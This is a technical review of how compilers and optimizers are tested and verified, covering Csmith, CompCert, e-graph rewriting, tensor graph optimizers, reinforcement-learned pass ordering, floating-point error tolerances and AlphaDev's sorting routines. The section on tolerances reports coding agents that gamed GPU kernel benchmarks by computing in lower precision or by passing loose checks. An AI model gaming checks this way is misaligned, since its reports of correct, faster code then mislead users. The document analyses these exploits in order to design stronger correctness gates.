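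"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. At least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part that performs general optimizations.

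GCC's own test suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that only to 75.58%. The bugs mostly came from unusual combinations of features in code that the existing tests already reached, so they could not have been predicted from test coverage.

CompCert's bugs were in the parts that Leroy had listed as trusted. Six were in the unproved front end. One of them affected this function:

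```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0, the result an unsigned comparison would give, because −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned number. Two other bugs came from the formal definition of PowerPC, which left out the size limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, which does not fit in that field. The assembler rejected that instruction.

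Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with Csmith and found no bugs in its middle end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence for proving each step, though somewhat weaker because CompCert has fewer optimizations to get wrong. The tests also left out floating-point code, recursion and dynamic memory allocation, which Csmith did not generate.

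### Equality saturation and a single unsound rule

CompCert applies its passes in a fixed order, and an early rewrite can block a later one. For example, if a compiler first replaces the multiplication in `(a * 2) / 2` with a shift, giving `(a << 1) / 2`, it can no longer apply a rule that cancels multiplication by 2 against division by 2.

Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping every version in an e-graph, which groups expressions it treats as equal into classes. Applying a rule adds an expression to a class or merges two classes, and never deletes anything. If two classes merge, the e-graph also merges any larger expressions that differ only in which of the two they contain. The process ends when no rule adds anything new, or at a time limit. The optimizer then picks the expression in the original program's class that a cost function ranks best.

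Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, introduced a fast, reusable library for this technique and used `(a * 2) / 2` as their example. These four rules reduce it to `a`:

| Rule | Effect on the e-graph |
|---|---|
| x × 2 → x << 1 | adds a << 1 to the class of a × 2 |
| (x × y) / z → x × (y / z) | adds a × (2 / 2) to the class of the whole expression |
| x / x → 1, if x is not 0 | merges 2 / 2 with 1 |
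| x × 1 → x | merges the whole expression with a |

All four are true of real numbers, but the second is false for machine integers because the doubling can wrap around. The e-graph still treats the expression as equal to a.

This rule can go wrong even without overflow. If the optimizer also has a rule that multiplication works in either order, it can rewrite the expression as (2 × a) / 2. The second rule then turns this into 2 × (a / 2), which rounds odd numbers down to even ones. The e-graph now has 2 × (a / 2) in the same class as a, so if another part of the program uses 2 × (a / 2) for that rounding, the optimizer will replace it with a and lose the rounding.

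The problem gets worse if the program also contains (2 × 1) / 2. Direct calculation gives 1, while the faulty rule gives 2 × (1 / 2), which is 0, so the e-graph merges the classes of 1 and 0. With two sound rules, y → y × 1 and y × 0 → 0, every number y in the program then equals y × 1, therefore y × 0, and therefore 0. The fastest version of any calculation is now the constant 0, so one bad rule has led to the same `return 0` that wins when an optimizer scores only speed.

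A faulty rewrite rule can do more harm in an e-graph than in ordinary rewriting, because the false equality spreads to every expression that uses either side, rather than affecting only the places where the compiler applies the rule. The optimizer also tends to choose the incorrect expressions, because an expression that wrongly skips some work usually scores better on the cost function.

Users of egg can attach facts to each class, such as its constant value or the range of numbers it can hold, and write rules that depend on those facts. For unsigned 8-bit numbers, rewriting (x × 2) / 2 to x is sound if x is known to be below 128, because x × 2 then fits in 8 bits. The example constant-folding code from Willsey and colleagues also stops with an error if a class contains two different constants. That would catch the merger of 0 and 1, but not the merger of a with 2 × (a / 2), because neither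 is a constant.

A subtler difficulty is that refinement allows replacement in only one direction, while an e-graph treats expressions in the same class as interchangeable. With LLVM's undef values, an optimizer may replace `x + x` with `x * 2` but not the reverse. If an e-graph puts both in one class, the optimizer may wrongly replace `x * 2` with `x + x` because the addition scores better under its cost function.

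An optimizer limited to sound rules can still find new ways to speed up programs. Spores, a linear algebra optimizer built on egg, used a short list of basic identities to derive all 84 of the hand-written rules for sums and products in Apache SystemML, a machine learning system. It also found new rules that made programs 1.2 to 5 times as fast.

### Tensor graphs in TASO and PET

Neural networks suit such rewriting because a program can represent one as a graph of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). For example, matrix multiplication is associative, so (A × B) × C = A × (B × C). If A and B are 1,000 by 1,000 matrices and C is a single column, computing the left side takes about a billion multiplications, while the right side takes two million.

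Engineers usually write these rules by hand. In 2019, TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, had 155 of them in about 53,000 lines of code. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) generates them automatically. Like Bansal and Aiken's superoptimizer, TASO enumerates all small candidates, here graphs of the available operations, and uses a prover to check the pairs whose outputs match on random inputs. The prover works from 43 hand-written properties, such as the linearity of convolution, an operation that slides a small filter over an image. The operator definitions and properties took 1,400 lines. TASO ran five neural networks at least as fast as existing frameworks did, and up to 2.8 times as fast.

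Every pair of graphs that passed TASO's tests was also proved equivalent, unlike in Bansal and Aiken's experiment with x86 code. Jia and colleagues attribute this to tensor graphs having a lot of arithmetic and no branches, so a wrong graph almost always gives a visibly wrong output. The exception was ReLU, an operation that discards information by turning negative numbers into 0. Its many zeros made too many useless pairs match, so they replaced it with x(x + 1) + 1 during the search.

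TASO's proofs depend on the 43 properties being correct. The team reviewed the properties by hand and checked them on small tensors, which exposed several bugs in the operator specifications. Proving the rules from the properties was easier. Willsey and colleagues repeated that step with egg in 1.56 seconds, compared with 24.65 seconds for the Z3 solver.

PET relaxes the requirement that every step be correct. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *PET*, allow a rewrite that gets only part of the output right, and PET then adds code to correct the rest. To see why this could help, suppose a program replaces each number in a row with the sum of itself and its neighbors, counting anything beyond the ends as 0. It has two short rows to process, and the hardware is faster on long ones, so the optimizer joins them:

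| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Correct sums | 3, 6, 5 | 9, 15, 11 |
| Sums after joining | 3, 6, **9** | **12**, 15, 11 |

Only the two sums beside the join are wrong. With rows of 1,000 numbers, still only two of the 2,000 results would be wrong, and recomputing them would take very little computation. An optimizer that requires full equivalence at each step would never join the rows.

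PET was up to 2.5 times as fast as existing systems. Its safety depends on finding every incorrect position in the output, which is feasible because most tensor operations are linear in each input and follow the same pattern across large regions of the output. Speed also has to be measured after correction, because an optimizer that timed the uncorrected version would favor rewrites that need a lot of repair.

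### Reinforcement learning with a fixed set of moves

In reinforcement learning, the action space is the set of moves open to the model. A model that writes code freely can make a mistake anywhere. If its action space contains only a compiler's existing transformations, and those are correct, the code it produces may be slow but will still do what the original program did.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, trained language models to choose and order LLVM's optimization passes. There are 125 possible actions: 124 individual passes and `-Oz`, LLVM's standard setting for small code. The model doesn't see the program itself, only its instruction count and 56 statistics such as the number of branches. It proposes a sequence of passes and calls a tool that compares the result with `-Oz`. If the sequence is no better, the model calls a second tool that searches for one, and if that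 fails too it falls back on `-Oz`. The reward has two parts:

> reward = points for following this procedure + weight × share of the original instructions removed

The largest model, with seven billion parameters, produced programs with 8.46% fewer instructions than `-Oz` on average and took 26 seconds per program. OpenTuner, the best conventional method tested, achieved 6.09% in 200 seconds. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the model's own choices, because the search tool supplies some of the sequences. A three-billion-parameter model sometimes skipped the comparison and went straight to the search tool. It followed the full procedure on fewer than half of the test programs, yet it removed more instructions than a smaller model that followed it more often.

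Compiler-R1's reward measures size, which is a poor guide to speed. For instance, copying a loop's body several times adds instructions but often saves time. The reward also includes no check that the program still works. If an unusual order of passes triggers an LLVM bug that deletes necessary code, the instruction count falls and the reward rises. Yang and colleagues found that developers can run into bugs quite often when they use a compiler in ways that haven't been well tested, such as with unusual options, and a learned sequence of passes is far from what is well tested.

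The reward is closer to real speed in an environment for MLIR, a compiler framework used in machine learning. In *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler* (Bendib, Aouadj and Baghdadi, 2024), a small neural network chooses among five transformations of tensor operations: splitting loops into blocks that fit in the processor's fast memory, running blocks in parallel, swapping the order of loops, using vector instructions, and turning a convolution into a matrix multiplication. A mask removes choices that are not allowed at a given point. The team picked operations for which these transformations need no legality check afterward.

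Choosing the details as well as the transformation makes the action space large. With seven loops and five block sizes, there are 161,292 possible actions at each step. The network therefore makes a series of small choices, first the transformation and then a block size for each loop. Its reward is

> reward = log(old running time ÷ new running time)

The reward for each step is the logarithm of its speedup, because speedups multiply while reinforcement learning adds up rewards. A step that doubles the speed and another that triples it earn log 2 + log 3, which equals log 6, the reward for a sixfold speedup. In most experiments, the team timed the code only once, after the last step, because this trained the network faster and worked about as well. Code that took more than ten times as long as the original received a penalty.

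On 67 operations from real neural networks, the optimized code was 1.39 times as fast as TensorFlow's (geometric mean). It was 7.55 times as fast for matrix multiplication but only about a quarter as fast for pooling, which shrinks an image by summarizing small patches of it. An exhaustive search over the same transformations did equally badly on pooling, which supports Bendib and colleagues' view that missing transformations, rather than the learning, caused the slowdown. The version that Tirichine, Ameur and colleagues (2026) presented at the CGO compiler conference has a more compact way of choosing the loop order. They trained it on particle physics code and on code from PyTorch, another machine learning framework.

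### Adding steps without adding errors

Pooling shows the main drawback of a fixed set of steps, which is that no amount of search or training can reach code the steps don't lead to. STOKE's developers had met the same limit when small correct changes failed to turn one algorithm into another. Adding steps can make more code reachable, but any new step may be wrong, and experts have written faulty rules for LLVM. Proving each step correct is safer but slow, since a CompCert pass takes between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of Coq.

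Larger steps can be derived automatically from the smaller ones in a language's formal definition. *Compiling by Proving* (Zhao, Hildenbrandt and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. In the definition it uses, a single addition takes five rules, which do things like check the stack and charge a fee. The system proves the combined effect of the five rules and replaces them with one. It did this for 131 of the machine's 149 instructions, which then needed 89.6% fewer rule applications on average. The original rules remain available for cases the new ones don't cover. This makes existing steps faster to apply but does not introduce new algorithms. For those, an optimizer has to write code freely and prove each result, as coding agents now do in Lean.

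A speed reward over existing compiler passes also needs protection against faulty passes. The optimizer could run a validator such as Alive2 on only the final program, instead of on every candidate, and still catch many of the errors that faulty passes introduce. During training, a program would have to pass this check to earn the speed reward.

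## Trading bounded accuracy for speed in floating-point code

Requiring an optimizer to reproduce a program's output exactly makes sense for integer code, which has one right answer for each input, but often not for floating-point code, which only approximates real numbers. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0. Neighboring doubles are 2 apart at that size, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the processor rounds it to 10¹⁶. Reordering the calculation as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

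A validator that requires equality would reject the reordered version, although it is more accurate. GCC and Clang also keep floating-point operations in the order the programmer wrote by default. A correctness gate that accepts such rewrites needs a tolerance, a limit on the candidate's error. But a speed reward favors candidates that use up the tolerance wherever doing so saves time, so the tolerance has to exclude every error that would matter to the user.

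### Three measures of error

Absolute error is the distance between the computed result and the exact one. Relative error is that distance divided by the size of the exact result. A unit in the last place (ULP) is the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers, which grows with their magnitude. For doubles it is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1, and 2 at 10¹⁶. To measure an error in ULPs, optimizers usually count how many representable numbers apart the two results are.

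| Exact result | Computed result | Absolute error | Relative error | Error in ULPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ + 2 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | undefined | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The first row has the largest absolute error, even though its result is the next double above 10¹⁶. The error in the last row is too small to matter for most purposes, but it is enormous in ULPs because so many doubles lie close to zero. A limit of 10 ULPs is therefore very strict near zero, while an absolute limit of 0.01 accepts almost anything there.

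### STOKE with an error tolerance

The original STOKE counted wrong bits, which works badly for floating-point results. The number 1 and the next smaller double are one ULP apart, but they differ in 53 of their 64 bits. In *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (2014), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken replaced the bit count with an error term that includes a tolerance, η:

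> error on one test = max(0, distance from the reference result in ULPs − η)

With the tolerance η set to 10 ULPs, a candidate that is 3 ULPs off has an error of 0, and one that is 12 ULPs off has an error of 2. Within the tolerance, only speed affects a candidate's score.

Solvers could not verify most of the resulting rewrites, so the team searched for the input on which each rewrite had its largest error. They used the same kind of random search that STOKE uses on programs, but changed inputs instead of code and favored larger errors. This search would find the worst input if it ran forever. Because it has to stop, the largest error it finds may be smaller than the true maximum, so the result is statistical evidence rather than a proof.

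The evidence is stronger when the error changes gradually from one input to the next, because the search can then move toward inputs with larger errors. The search has no such guidance toward an error at a single isolated input, such as the error at zero in STOKE's faulty version of signum in Schaap's study.

STOKE produced reduced-precision versions of functions from Intel's handwritten numeric library that were up to six times as fast as the originals. Two whole programs, a physics simulation and a ray tracer, ran over 30% faster. Gains on whole programs are smaller because only part of the program gets faster. If a function takes 30% of a program's running time, making it six times as fast speeds up the program by a third.

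Schaap found that allowing errors of up to 30 ULPs did not significantly speed up STOKE's version of a function that searches for a root of a cubic polynomial. Another test function added up evenly spaced numbers in a loop. STOKE did not find the short formula that gives the same sum, apart from rounding, without the loop.

As printed, STOKE's only rewrite of that function never stops if the requested count of numbers is two or more, and it is reliably correct only if the count is zero. Schaap suspects that STOKE's test generator treats long loops as infinite. If so, it would have discarded nearly every random test with a positive count, leaving tests on which the correct sum is zero.

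### Herbie and its successors

Herbie was originally designed to make code more accurate, even if that made it slower. Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions*, use √(x + 1) − √x as an example. At x = 10¹⁶, double precision gives 0, while the true value is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Herbie rewrites the expression as 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x), which avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers and gives the right value.

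Herbie runs the program on 256 random inputs and computes the correct results using as much extra precision as needed. It then finds the operations that introduce the most error, rewrites them using rules of algebra, and keeps every version that is the most accurate on at least one input. The final program can use different versions for different input ranges. With enough branches, it could fit each of the 256 inputs separately, so Herbie adds a branch only if doing so reduces the average error by at least one bit.

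Each additional bit of error doubles the distance in units in the last place (ULPs). On 28 textbook problems, Herbie improved accuracy by up to 60 bits, averaged over a problem's inputs, and the median program became 40% slower.

An average can hide large errors. On nearly all sampled inputs, the test programs had either fewer than 8 bits of error or more than 48, so the average mostly reflects how many inputs have large errors. A program that is 60 bits off on 1% of inputs and exact on the rest averages 0.6 bits of error, less than a program that is one bit off everywhere. Herbie reduced the largest error found by more than one bit in only seven of the 28 programs. Panchekha and colleagues state that Herbie cannot guarantee a worst-case bound, and they suggest checking its output with a tool that can.

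Herbie was also tested with a large set of mostly false rules. It took twice as long but produced the same programs, because the false rules did not improve accuracy and Herbie discarded their results. In an exact optimizer built on an e-graph, one false rule can be disastrous. But Herbie's protection depends on optimizing for accuracy. When speed counts too, a false rule can survive if it saves time and fails on few inputs. If it fails on 1% of inputs, a test on 256 random inputs has about an 8% chance of missing every failure.

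Herbie 1.5 added a mode that returns several programs, from the fastest to the most accurate, instead of only the most accurate. *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (Saiki, Ponce and colleagues, 2024) presents Chassis, which also takes account of the machine, programming language or library that will run the code. A description of each target lists its operations, and gives for each one the real-number formula it approximates and a number estimating how long it takes to run. For example, that number is 4 for the fast approximate reciprocal in Intel's vector instructions and 10 for an ordinary division.

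Chassis treats two programs as equal if they approximate the same real-number formula, so reordering a sum is sound in this sense even though it changes the floating-point result. It measures each candidate's rounding error separately, on sampled inputs. Separating the two checks guards against programs that compute a different formula, but the limit on rounding error is tested only on the samples, and other inputs could exceed it.

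On 547 benchmarks and nine targets, Chassis's programs were up to twice as fast as Herbie's at the same accuracy. Its cost model predicts a program's running time by adding up estimates for its operations, and the predictions had a moderate to strong correlation with actual running times. Saiki and colleagues note some clear exceptions, which arise partly because many operations take longer on some inputs than on others.

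*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) uses Herbie to find which new mathematical functions would most benefit a program. In PROJ, a library for map projections, the tool found that many formulas need log((1 + x) / (1 − x)). An expert can compute this with a short polynomial that is accurate for |x| below 0.1716. In one of PROJ's projections, x depends on how far the Earth departs from a sphere and never exceeds 0.082, so the polynomial is safe there. At x = 0.9, it would return about 2.87 instead of 2.94.

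New functions of this kind made individual calculations up to 2.2 times as fast at fixed accuracy. When Regehr and colleagues substituted them automatically into five compiled projections, the largest speedup was 5%, and some projections became slower but more accurate.

### Proving a bound over an input range

FPTaylor, Rosa and Daisy prove an upper limit on the rounding error for every input in a stated range. To see how this works, take (x + 1) − x for a double x between 0 and 1,000. In this range, each operation returns the exact result times 1 + e, where |e| is at most u = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Each operation has its own e:

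1. The addition gives (x + 1)(1 + e₁).
2. Subtracting x leaves 1 + (x + 1)e₁, and rounding multiplies this by 1 + e₂.
3. The exact answer is 1, so the error is (x + 1)e₁ + e₂ + (x + 1)e₁e₂.
4. The last term is negligible, so the error is at most about (x + 2)u.
5. This is largest at x = 1,000, where it is 1,002u, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³.

The largest actual error in this range is about half the bound. If the program stays the same but its inputs can go up to 10¹⁶, the same formula gives a bound of about 1.1, and the actual error at x = 10¹⁶ is 1.

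An optimizer can use such bounds to choose a precision. In 32-bit single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, and the bound for x up to 1,000 becomes 0.00006. The optimizer can switch to single precision, which is usually faster, if the tolerance is 0.0001, but it has to keep double precision if the tolerance is 0.000001.

*On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2017) describes how the tools automate this reasoning. FPTaylor keeps the terms with a single e, as in step 4, and bounds the rest separately. It looks for the largest possible value by repeatedly splitting the input range and discarding parts that cannot produce it. Rosa tracks the range of each intermediate value and its error separately, and records which errors come from the same source so that they can cancel. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) compared several tools, and FPTaylor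 had the tightest bounds on 24 of 30 benchmarks.

Rosa can also work as a compiler. It takes a real-number formula, the input ranges and an error limit, and chooses a precision that meets the limit. Its successor, Daisy, combines choosing a precision with rewriting the formula, as described in *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting* (Darulova, Horn and Sharma, 2017). For example, replacing a × b + a × c with a × (b + c) saves a multiplication but can increase the rounding error, so Daisy has to calculate a new bound. Daisy guarantees the error limit but not a speedup, because modern hardware makes running time hard to predict.

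These proofs work best on short formulas. FPTaylor cannot handle very large expressions, according to *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* (2020), which introduces a tool for longer code without loops. A bound that covers every input can also be much larger than typical errors. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) starts from FPTaylor's expansion but seeks a bound that holds with a stated probability.

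### What -ffast-math permits

GCC and Clang have an option, `-ffast-math`, that relaxes the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Among other things, it lets the compiler:

- reorder additions and multiplications
- replace a division with multiplication by a reciprocal
- assume that no value is infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0 ÷ 0)
- ignore the difference between 0 and −0

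The option permits certain rewrites but doesn't limit how much they may change the result. Reordering can improve accuracy by turning (x + 1) − x into 1. It can also ruin compensated summation, a method of adding many numbers accurately. After computing t = s + y, that method calculates (t − s) − y to recover the rounding error. In real arithmetic this is always 0, so the compiler may delete it. Because the compiler assumes that no value is NaN, it may also remove a programmer's check for NaN, much as GCC removed the null check in Linux's TUN driver.

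Panchekha and colleagues left the option off in their experiments because it often undid Herbie's improvements, but Saiki and colleagues found that it made the 547 benchmarks faster and left their combined accuracy about the same or slightly better. Their accuracy figure combines averages over many inputs and programs, so a few could still have serious errors. They also mention Icing, a language whose verified compiler applies such optimizations only where it can prove them safe.

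Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025), in *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, prove a bound for one common optimization. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c with a single rounding instead of two. Their machine-checked proof shows that the fused result is within ε of the ordinary one, provided that the values stay finite. Leaving out very small terms, the bound is

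> ε = u × (|ab + c| + 2|ab| + |c|)

(The paper prints abc in place of ab + c in the first term.) Suppose a and b are both 1 + 2⁻³⁰, and c is −(1 + 2⁻²⁹). The ordinary calculation gives 0, while the fused one gives the exact answer, 2⁻⁶⁰. The difference is well within ε, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ here. But the relative error of the ordinary result is 100%, so the reference program would fail a relative tolerance measured from the exact answer, while the candidate would pass.

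So far the proof covers only this optimization in double precision, and Tekriwal and Sarracino matched the variables of the two versions by hand. *LLM4FP* (2025) uses a language model to write programs whose results differ between compilers. Because compilers can fuse operations even without `-ffast-math`, its baseline disables both optimization and fusing.

### What a tolerance has to specify

Coding agents that optimize GPU kernels have exploited loose tolerances. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the most common exploit was to calculate in a lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Checks beyond the numerical comparison caught this in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. These kernels would have met the specification if it had consisted only of the tolerance. If a task requires a minimum precision for intermediate results, the specification has to include that requirement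 and the evaluation has to check for it.

The error measure has to suit the size of the results. Agarwal and colleagues examined a KernelBench task for softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, a typical share is about 0.0000025, yet the benchmark accepted absolute errors of up to 0.01. One incorrect kernel with a believable speedup processed each block of 1,024 numbers separately, so the shares in a row added up to 384 instead of 1. Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the error by the overall size of the correct output, which gives an output of all zeros an error of 100%. They also check properties that the operation guarantees, such as rows adding up to 1.

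A gate can also reject an accurate program if it measures error from a less accurate reference. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) describes a GPU kernel that returned 0.00146484 when the accurate value was 0.00146491. The reference program worked in lower precision and returned 0.0018158, so a standard comparison rejected the more accurate kernel. Where possible, gates should compare both programs with a high-precision result.

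A fixed tolerance is hard to set because correct programs make larger errors on some inputs than on others. For one kernel, Shi found that correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of nearly degenerate data. A limit of 0.125 everywhere gives an optimizer 20 times as much room for error as it needs on ordinary inputs. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened such limits about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

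Shi's tool, numoracle, instead calculates an error limit for each output from the actual input and a list of the places where the program may round. It detected 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances each detected between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in the main tests of correct kernels, which comprised 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs.

The standard error limits in numoracle are based on the assumption that rounding errors average out to zero, which can make them much tighter than worst-case limits. For a sum of a million single-precision products, the worst-case limit is about 6% of the sum of the products' absolute values. If the errors are random and independent, the total error exceeds 0.05% of that sum in fewer than one in 30 million cases. The assumption fails on some structured inputs, such as arrays of identical values, so numoracle also has a mode that uses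 worst-case limits.

A speed reward makes the choice between worst-case and average error more important. If the limit applies to the average, an optimizer can save time by handling rare inputs badly, as long as it is accurate on common ones. A worst-case limit prevents this only if the gate proves that the limit holds or searches hard for inputs that violate it. An adequate specification for (x + 1) − x would require the result to be within 10⁻¹² of the exact answer for every double x from 0 to 1,000. The reference program meets this specification, as does the constant 1, which is faster, but the single-precision version does not.

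## AlphaDev's sorting routines and the dispute over their gains

Sorting needs no error tolerance, because the output either contains the same values as the input in ascending order or is wrong. In June 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system, had found algorithms "surpassing those honed by scientists and engineers over decades". Its best-known routines sort three, four or five items. These run very often, because standard libraries sort a long list by splitting it into pieces and using a special routine for the shortest ones.

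AlphaDev's sorting routines are correct. The dispute is over how new they are and how much time they save.

### The assembly game

AlphaDev treats writing a program as a single-player game, as Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. The player starts with an empty program and adds one x86 instruction per move. After each move, AlphaDev runs the program on a set of test inputs and calculates a reward with two terms. The correctness term compares the outputs with the sorted lists. The speed term either penalizes the program for its length or uses its measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and the player wins by producing a program that is correct and fast.

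AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for playing chess and Go. Its neural network takes as input the instructions so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running them. It gives each possible next instruction a probability and separately predicts the future rewards for correctness and speed. A tree search uses these numbers to explore promising continuations, and the instruction it explores most is the most likely to be added next. Training brings the probabilities closer to the search's choices and the predictions closer to the actual rewards. The predictions are important because a half-written program sorts very little, and one wrong instruction can ruin a finished program.

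For routines that sort a fixed number of items, the speed term was program length. For harder tasks, such as sorting any list of up to five items, AlphaDev used running time. Each measurement covered 10,000 random lists, and AlphaDev collected 1,000 measurements across ten machines. It kept the fifth percentile because most interference makes a program slower. Because timing is slow, AlphaDev relied on the network's predictions during the search and timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The largest search that Mankowitz and colleagues report for AlphaDev covered 12 million programs, of which it would have timed fewer than 240.

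### Why 13 tests can prove a three-item sort

Tests can prove a program correct if it sorts a fixed number of items and only copies and compares them. Suppose such a program receives the list 2, 1, 3 and then the list 70, −5, 900. Both have the smallest value in the middle and the largest at the end, so every comparison comes out the same way and the program makes the same copies. If it sorts the first list, it must also sort the second, so one test covers every list with that ordering.

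Three items have 13 possible orderings:

- six in which all three values differ
- six in which exactly two are equal, since there are three ways to choose the pair, and its value can be lower or higher than the third
- one in which all three are equal

Four items have 75 orderings and five have 541. Three 32-bit integers can take 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, but 13 tests are enough to catch any error. AlphaDev could therefore run a complete correctness check inside its training loop, which Massalin's superoptimizer and STOKE could not do for the functions they handled.

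The orderings with ties are necessary. This program sorts any two different numbers a and b, using a spare register t:

```
cmp    a, b
cmovl  t, a      if a < b: t = a
cmovg  t, b      if a > b: t = b
cmovg  b, a      if a > b: b = a
mov    a, t      a = t
```

If a and b are equal, none of the conditional moves runs, and the last line replaces a with whatever t held before. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) searched for short sorting programs, tested them only on orderings without ties, and argued that these were enough. The program above is a counterexample, although the three-item program printed in the paper does handle ties correctly.

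Testing only lists of zeros and ones can miss errors in AlphaDev's sorting programs. Human experts usually build short sorts as sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list, but this rule may not hold for AlphaDev's programs because they compare and move items in separate instructions. In the supplement to their paper, Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. The shortest correct program AlphaDev found for four items has 28 instructions, so a reward for short programs would have favored the incorrect one if the tests had used only zeros and ones.

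For routines that sort six to eight items, AlphaDev's developers restricted which conditional moves it could use. They proved that, under this restriction, testing a routine on every sequence of zeros and ones is enough to show that it sorts correctly. For eight items, this reduced the number of tests from 545,835 to 256.

The ordering argument depends on several assumptions:

- The program never does arithmetic on the items or compares them with constants. Otherwise it could treat 1, 2, 3 differently from 10, 20, 30.
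- The program never uses data left over in a register. AlphaDev's rules forbid this.
- Any two values have a definite order. A floating-point NaN does not, because it is neither less than, equal to nor greater than any number.
- The comparison instructions match the type of the items, since signed and unsigned comparisons place negative numbers differently.

AlphaDev also produced variable-length routines, which sort any list up to a maximum length. The same argument applies to each length separately, if the program uses the length only to choose a branch and never compares it with an item. Lists of one to five items have 633 orderings in total. Mankowitz and colleagues released exhaustive tests for both these and the fixed-length routines.

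The argument does not work for VarInt, a routine that turns a sequence of bytes back into an integer, because decoding requires arithmetic. The correctness reward for this task used 80 inputs that covered common cases. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human-written one, but passing those tests does not prove it correct.

The proof covers the assembly code of the sorting routines. LLVM's C++ library, libc++, contains C++ versions that the team derived from that code, so the correctness of those versions also depends on the translation and the compiler.

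### The instruction missing from sort3

A sorting network for three items needs three compare-and-swap steps. On x86, each step takes four instructions: one copy, one comparison and two conditional moves. With three instructions to load the items and three to store them, the total is 18, compared with 17 in AlphaDev's version, sort3.

The saving comes in the last step. The first step has already put b and c in order, so b is no larger than c. The second step has stored the smaller of a and c in t, and the larger in c, which now holds the largest of the three. Register a still holds its original value. The last step has to put the smallest item in a and the middle one in t:

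```
mov    a, t      a = t            (AlphaDev leaves this out)
cmp    t, b
cmovge a, b      if t >= b: a = b
cmovl  t, b      if t < b:  t = b
```

There are two cases:

1. If t is at least b, the third line overwrites a with b, so it makes no difference what a held before.
2. If t is less than b, it is also less than the original c, because b was no larger than c. But t is the smaller of a and c, so it must equal a, and copying t into a changes nothing.

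The copy can be removed only because of what the first step guarantees. Without that step, the shorter version would turn a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1 into 3, 2, 3 and lose the 1. Ullrich and Hack note that ordinary compiler methods for removing copies cannot find this optimization, because it requires reasoning about minimums and maximums.

Justine Tunney, who writes a C library, ran the assembly fragment that DeepMind had published and reported in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023) that it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. She correctly concluded that the fragment is only part of sort3 and needs the first step, which puts the last two items in order. But the last two items in her list were already in order, so the fragment should have sorted it. Her translation apparently reversed the comparisons, because `cmp` in the syntax she used takes its operands in the opposite order from AlphaDev's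 notation. Her complete version of sort3 works with or without the extra copy.

### Programs shorter than the stated minimum

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop to save space. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It packs the results of three comparisons into a number, then uses a table to convert that number into each item's position.

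The 14-instruction program refutes the claim as written. The other program is a weaker counterexample because it reads the processor's carry bit, which records unsigned comparisons. Its code declares the items as signed integers, but the printed version wrongly sorts −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1. It would pass all 13 ordering tests if the test values were positive.

Ullrich and Hack confirmed a narrower claim. They allowed only copies, comparisons and conditional moves between registers, and found that the shortest program for sorting three items has 11 instructions, or 17 with the six loads and stores. For four items they proved a minimum of 20 instructions, or 28 with loads and stores. AlphaDev's program and the human one both have 28.

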